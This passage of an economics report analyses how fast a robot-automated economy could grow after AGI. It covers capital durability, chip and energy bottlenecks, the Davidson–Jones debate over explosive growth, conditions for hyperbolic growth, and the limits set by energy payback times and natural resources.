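A fast-growing economy would build much flimsier equipment, because high returns elsewhere make it expensive to tie up capital in durable machines. Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 30 years, while another that does the same job costs $60 and lasts five. The first loses about $3 of value a year and the second $12. At 5% interest, the durable machine costs about $8 a year in total and the cheap one $15. If capital can earn 80% a year elsewhere, the durable machine costs $83 and the cheap one $60. Such an economy would also do without offices, parking lots and driver's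 cabs.

Older methods can help for a similar reason. A steel mill in 1947 used many workers and relatively little machinery. Once robot labor is cheap, that method may be better than a modern mill's, which saves labor with expensive equipment. Binder finds that, with free labor, the growth rate implied by US production methods has more than halved since 1947. Growth rises substantially when the model can choose among methods from five years for the 97 goods that are similar enough to compare.

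Together these changes bring Binder's central estimate to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling every four to eight months with full reinvestment, or roughly every seven to 14 months after allowing for consumption as before. These figures are much less secure than the earlier ones because the limits on how far the cost of each kind of equipment could fall are guesses by the AI model Claude, unsupported by measurements, and Binder did not recalculate the effects of resource depletion. The savings from removing offices and other facilities for people are the most convincing part.

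### Chips, customers and the chance that it happens

Computer chips are an obvious potential bottleneck. A single advanced chip plant costs more than $10 billion, and that cost has tended to double every four years, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). Only one company, ASML, makes the roughly $300 million lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* adds that better analysis cannot replace production experience, because engineers have to run real wafers through a plant to find out why some chips fail.

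Binder, posting as djbinder, replies that chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. The arithmetic supports this for steady growth. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, an economy more than triples in two years, so an industry whose plants take two years to open needs to start about three times as many as it would if they opened immediately. If chip plants are 1% of all capital, tripling that is affordable.

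The reply is weaker for the first few years, when there is no larger chip industry to rely on. Binder concedes that a broader sector of the tables could hide a chip bottleneck. The reply also assumes that AI needs about as much computing as a human brain. Binder agrees that if it needed a thousand times more, growth could be much slower, at least until computing became cheaper.

Demand for so much output is also uncertain. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production. This would keep factories busy for the first three or four doublings, provided that people had the income to buy the goods. Beyond that, the case for continued demand depends on rivalry between countries. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would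 produce about twice as much as the second after two years. Military competition could therefore sustain investment long after consumers had enough, but this is a political claim that input-output tables cannot support.

Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast episode with Binder, and objected that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". He is right, and Binder partly agrees. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation will not happen, and says they may be right.

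Binder argues that growth could continue for a long time without full automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The earlier task model gives the same result when tasks cannot replace one another at all. Binder expects people to have automated the last tasks by then, which is plausible but is another forecast about technology.

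Regulation could also prevent the boom. Binder thinks a lasting ban is unlikely, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbors. *Taking AGI Literally Bananas* (2026) makes a similar point about slow adoption. If potential output doubles every year, an economy that closes only 3.5% of the gap to its potential each year will still more than double within five years. But this argument works poorly for factories, because their potential output doubles only if someone has built the last round of machines. Slow adoption would therefore slow the growth of potential output too.

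Current shortages fit Binder's account of the transition fairly well. An investor newsletter, Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, describes ASML and the chipmaker TSMC expanding quickly to meet AI demand, while power and permits become harder to get. OODA Loop's *Constraints to Growth Across Exponential Technologies* names electricity and skilled tradespeople as the limits on new infrastructure. Robots that could do electricians' work would remove the shortage of skilled tradespeople. Power would remain scarce for longer, since it is also the slowest major sector to expand in Binder's model.

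The model does not include regulators, so it does not account for permits. A predictable wait for permits need not slow steady growth much, since firms can apply years ahead and commit materials only after approval. But a cap on how many power plants regulators approve would limit growth directly, no matter how fast robots could build them.

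## How better technology could make growth accelerate, and what would limit it

The growth rates in the previous section are roughly constant because they are based on existing production methods. Growth accelerates only if expansion improves the technology, so that each round of machines is easier to make than the last.

### People, ideas and 150 years of steady growth

Davidson (2021) argued in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this kind of feedback drove growth for most of history. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The loop accelerates because an idea, unlike a tool, can be used by any number of people at once. Doubling the number of farms and farmers doubles the harvest. If the larger population also invents a better plow, every farm can use the design, and the harvest more than doubles.

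Annual growth in gross world product first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a model to such data, and its median date for the first year of growth above 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, is 2043. Davidson does not trust this extrapolation because the loop broke around 1880, when families in rich countries began having fewer children as incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer without increasing their number. AI workers could restore the loop, because people could spend extra output on building more of them, and the added workers would have more ideas.

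Davidson thinks, with about 75% confidence, that US growth has been steady for the last 150 years because the population kept growing. The number of researchers rose exponentially while ideas became harder to find, and the two trends roughly cancelled out. If he is right, the steady growth is weaker evidence against acceleration than it looks, and growth will slow as population growth slows unless machines do research too. Davidson also found that models of permanently steady growth usually work only if some parameter has exactly the right value. He therefore considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible.

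The evidence for the historical loop is mixed. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that developed in isolation and found that they ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE. But five regions is a very small sample, and growth rose faster around the industrial revolution than Roodman's model predicted, which suggests a one-time jump. The argument about AI workers does not depend entirely on this history, because models built to explain only modern growth also predict acceleration once capital can replace labor.

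Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He combined a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than a third that such AI would then cause explosive growth. He based the first estimate on surveys and forecasts that predate today's AI systems, so it is badly out of date. The second is more useful here, but it is a judgment about unknown bottlenecks, a question he says he spent very little time on. Economists in an earlier survey were far more skeptical. All of them thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, although the survey had not prompted them to consider advanced AI.

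### Is growth of 30% a year believable?

The economist Benjamin Jones, who co-developed the 2019 model of essential tasks, reviewed Davidson's report and thought 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth rates have risen tenfold before and could do so again. Jones replied that the ratio depends on the starting point, since a rise from 0.03% to 3% is a hundredfold. He said growth rates had historically risen by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument, but noted that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth in the same way.

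Jones and Davidson disagreed more deeply about bottlenecks. Jones wrote that self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them does not get anyone across town faster. Faster travel would require a new kind of vehicle, and inventing one requires time-consuming experiments. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson answered that output would quadruple.

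The two figures differ because they assume different elasticities of substitution between tasks. Davidson uses two thirds, while Jones's result implies about 0.37. Both figures also assume that workers stay in their present jobs. If everyone moved to the half of tasks that AI could not do, output would double again, to eight times its original level with Davidson's elasticity and three times with Jones's. Even a tripling would count as explosive growth if it happened within four years, so Jones's bottlenecks rule out lasting growth at 30% a year but do not rule out a short burst.

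Davidson also pointed out that giving everyone the consumption of a person who spends $1 million a year would raise world output a hundredfold. Doing this over 18 years would mean growth of about 30% a year, without new kinds of products. Jones doubted that AI would remove the corruption and weak property rights that keep many countries poor. The two were closer by the end of the exchange, when Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it, and Davidson agreed that the claim becomes less plausible the longer such growth has to last.

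Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) are more confident than Davidson. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". They think regulation, slow automation, unreliable AI and shortages of land, energy and capital are each unlikely to prevent it, and that the difficulty of research is very unlikely to.

Explosive growth could be unlikely even if no single obstacle is likely to prevent it. If six independent obstacles each had a 15% chance of preventing it, there would be a 62% chance that at least one did. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against combining the probabilities this way because several objections depend on the same elasticity between tasks. Their case against regulation as an obstacle is weaker than it looks. They cite England's failure to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers from going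 abroad between the 1780s and the 1840s. This shows how hard it is for one country to keep a technology from others, but it is little evidence about whether countries could agree to restrain it together.

They also calculate that, with no technical progress, an economy that saved 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year if the computing needed to replace a worker cost $15,000. At $150,000, it would have to save all of its output. The $15,000 figure assumes software as efficient as the human brain and does not include a robot body.

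### When automated research makes growth accelerate

Trammell and Korinek give a precise condition for acceleration. Let A be the level of technology and K the capital stock, and suppose machines do the research. Output is proportional to A·K^α, and technology improves at a rate proportional to K^ξ/A^β. The three exponents are:

- α, the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%
- ξ, the percentage by which technical progress speeds up when capital rises by 1%
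- β, the percentage by which progress slows when technology is 1% more advanced, because the easier ideas are gone

If capital grows in line with output, it is proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). Putting this into the formula for progress makes the growth rate of technology proportional to A raised to the power ξ/(1 − α) − β. When that power is positive, every improvement speeds up the next one, and growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The condition is therefore

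ξ/(1 − α) > β

Trammell and Korinek use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that puts the returns to research, ξ/β, at about one third for the US economy. Growth is then hyperbolic if 1/(1 − α) is greater than β/ξ, or about 3, which requires α to be above about 2/3. If production still needs people and α is one third, 1/(1 − α) is only 1.5 and the condition fails. If machines also do all the production and land receives 5% of income, α is 0.95 and 1/(1 − α) is 20, so the condition holds. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition and, with a research return of 0.32, put the threshold for α at 0.68.

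Automating research alone may not be enough to make growth accelerate, but automating production as well makes the condition for acceleration easy to meet. Research automation could still cause a large, temporary burst of growth. With software as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. Such a burst might produce the machines that automate everything else.

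AI researchers might also get better returns than human ones. As research expanded, it drew in less able people, whereas a laboratory could run many copies of its best AI system. Correcting for this raises the estimated return to three fifths, which is still slightly too low when α is one third (1.5 against the required 1.67). Returns have been about 5 in semiconductors and above 1 in software, enough to meet the condition at any α. But these fields move unusually fast, and their progress may come to depend on data from the rest of the economy, which more computing cannot supply.

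The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critique of both reports, expects research returns to fall toward zero without a major breakthrough. That would eventually stop the acceleration, but only after a large fall. When α is 0.95, the condition holds until returns drop to 0.05, less than a sixth of the current estimate. The critique also argues that gains in one industry may not add up across the economy, since an idea for making pizza may be no use for making hamburgers. If the variety of products grows as fast as research does, extra researchers may just be spread across more products.

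Some research may be impossible to speed up by adding researchers. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a thousand laboratories may finish little sooner than ten. Technology would then have a maximum rate of progress, and automation could only bring the economy closer to that rate. Past data do not settle whether such a limit exists, because steady progress by a growing number of researchers is consistent with both this explanation and the one in which ideas get harder to find.

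If machines did all the production, growth would still accelerate, but slowly. In the Y = AK + BL economy, the growth rate rises roughly in step with A. If A can improve by at most 2% a year, the growth rate takes at least about 35 years to double. If land is a fixed factor, the growth rate would instead settle at the steady rate given by the earlier formula. Research may be slower still if it depends on private firms, because an innovator profits only until someone finds something better. If improvements came ever faster, that period would shrink toward zero, and so would the incentive to invest.

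### Learning by building robots

Davidson and Hadshar argue that growth could also accelerate because production itself improves the technology, as in Hanson's learning-by-doing variation. They divide the industrial explosion into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace those workers, and finally nanotechnology uses atomic-scale machines to build things. The last stage could be the fastest because small machines, like small organisms, have more surface area for their weight and can take in material more quickly.

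In the robot stage, the speed-up depends on the experience curve, the fall in unit cost as cumulative production grows. If the cost of making a robot halves, the same stock can make twice as many in a year, and the growth rate doubles. Halving costs has taken 1 to 2.5 doublings of cumulative production in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy and about 3 in the economy as a whole. Davidson and Hadshar have no trustworthy data for robots, but estimate that the robot stock would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. The whole-economy figure comes from Bloom and colleagues, so it is the research return of one third in another form.

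The table below is this report's own calculation. It assumes an initial doubling time of one year, close to the initial rates that Davidson and Hadshar and Binder estimate. If the growth rate doubles after every n doublings of the stock, it equals 0.693·N^(1/n) per year, where N is the size of the stock relative to its starting size. Under this formula, the stock reaches infinity after n/0.693 years.

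| Doublings of the stock per doubling of the growth rate | Formula reaches infinity after | Doubling time once the stock is 1,000 times larger | Doubling time once it is a billion times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 years | 9 hours | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 4.3 years | 5 weeks | 9 hours |
| 5 | 7.2 years | 3 months | 6 days |
| 10 | 14.4 years | 6 months | 7 weeks |

With three doublings per speed-up, the stock would become infinite in under five years, so some physical limit must stop the growth before then. Davidson replies to this kind of objection that a model can be informative over a limited range even if it breaks down beyond it. That is reasonable, but the model's usefulness then depends heavily on how wide the range is. Construction lags alone could make it narrow. If new capital always took six months to start working, making it a thousand times easier to build would shorten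 the doubling time to about a month rather than nine hours.

### How far the acceleration could go

Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest time in which a robot population could double, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and Will MacAskill, also discusses the case for doubling every week. Flies and rats show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but a rat colony lives on food that plants have already made, so its doubling time leaves out the equivalent of mines and power stations.

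To check whether robots could become that fast before their number hit a physical limit, Davidson and Hadshar calculate how many the Earth could power. If robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet, and each needed 100 watts like a human body, there could be about 10^14 of them, or some 12,000 per person. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when they wrote, so the stock could grow a billionfold. That is enough growth to bring the doubling time below a week if costs halve with every one to five doublings, as the last column of the table shows.

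The weak step in Davidson and Hadshar's calculation is treating robots as if they were the whole economy. Factories and power plants already exist on a large scale and have much less room to grow than robots do. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before sunlight became a constraint. After a thousandfold expansion, the doubling time in the table is five weeks if costs halve every three doublings, and three months if they halve every five. If the rest of industry improves as slowly as the slowest energy technologies, with ten doublings per halving, growth would only be twice as fast by then. Using energy more efficiently would leave more room to grow, but doubling times of days look much harder to reach than the calculation suggests.

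Cheaper robots would also add little to growth. In Binder's calculation from the previous section, even free robots and computing barely raise the growth rate, because most of the cost lies in other capital. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories, machines and infrastructure could improve more slowly and hold back growth. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, the flimsier equipment and older methods described earlier only about double the growth rate, which gives some idea of how slowly this capital might improve. Engineers who set out to make capital reproduce quickly might do better.

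Binder examines that possibility for energy in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* (2026). A power system's energy payback time is the time it takes to generate the energy used to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, the payback time is ten days. An economy running on such panels can grow by at most a tenth a day, doubling about once a week, even if nothing else limits growth. For today's solar power, Binder calculates a payback time of about 1.6 years. That limits growth to 0.64 a year, or one doubling every 1.1 years, however good the robots are.

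Panels could be much quicker to replace if they did not have to last 25 years. Binder's design is a thin plastic film that robots would roll out on the ground and replace after a year. The system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometers of power lines, would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. Including factories and construction delays, Binder puts the shortest possible doubling time at 16 days, with a range of 9 to 23 days across different versions of the system.

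This design exists only on paper, and Binder developed it with the help of Claude. It needs a type of solar cell that no one yet produces at scale, and its battery catalyst, which has lasted hundreds of hours in tests, would have to last a year. Most of the improvement comes from using less material, which is more plausible than a large cut in the energy needed to make each kilogram. The best steel and aluminum plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and that ratio has barely changed in decades.

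The calculation makes a good case that energy need not prevent doubling in weeks, but other sectors might. With present methods, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year if energy were free, because machine tools and steel would then become the bottleneck. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to speed up than energy, since they need long supply chains and advanced manufacturing. Energy would still limit nanotechnology, which would take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it long distances.

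Natural resources could eventually stop the acceleration. If they are gross complements to machines, then once machines are plentiful, output grows only as fast as people find ways to get more from each unit of resources. If they get 2% more from each unit every year, output grows by 2% a year, no matter how many robots there are. In Trammell and Korinek's model, this slowdown begins only when resources take such a large share of income that the condition for hyperbolic growth no longer holds. With research returns of one third, that share would have to rise from less than 5% today to more than a third.

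Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials will be a serious limit, because people have always found substitutes or better ways to mine. They add that the human body shows a capable machine can be made mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. But past economies took decades to double, which gave people time to adjust. Trammell and Korinek note that other inputs are poor substitutes for energy in the short run but become better ones over longer periods. An economy that doubles every few months would double many times before other inputs became better substitutes.
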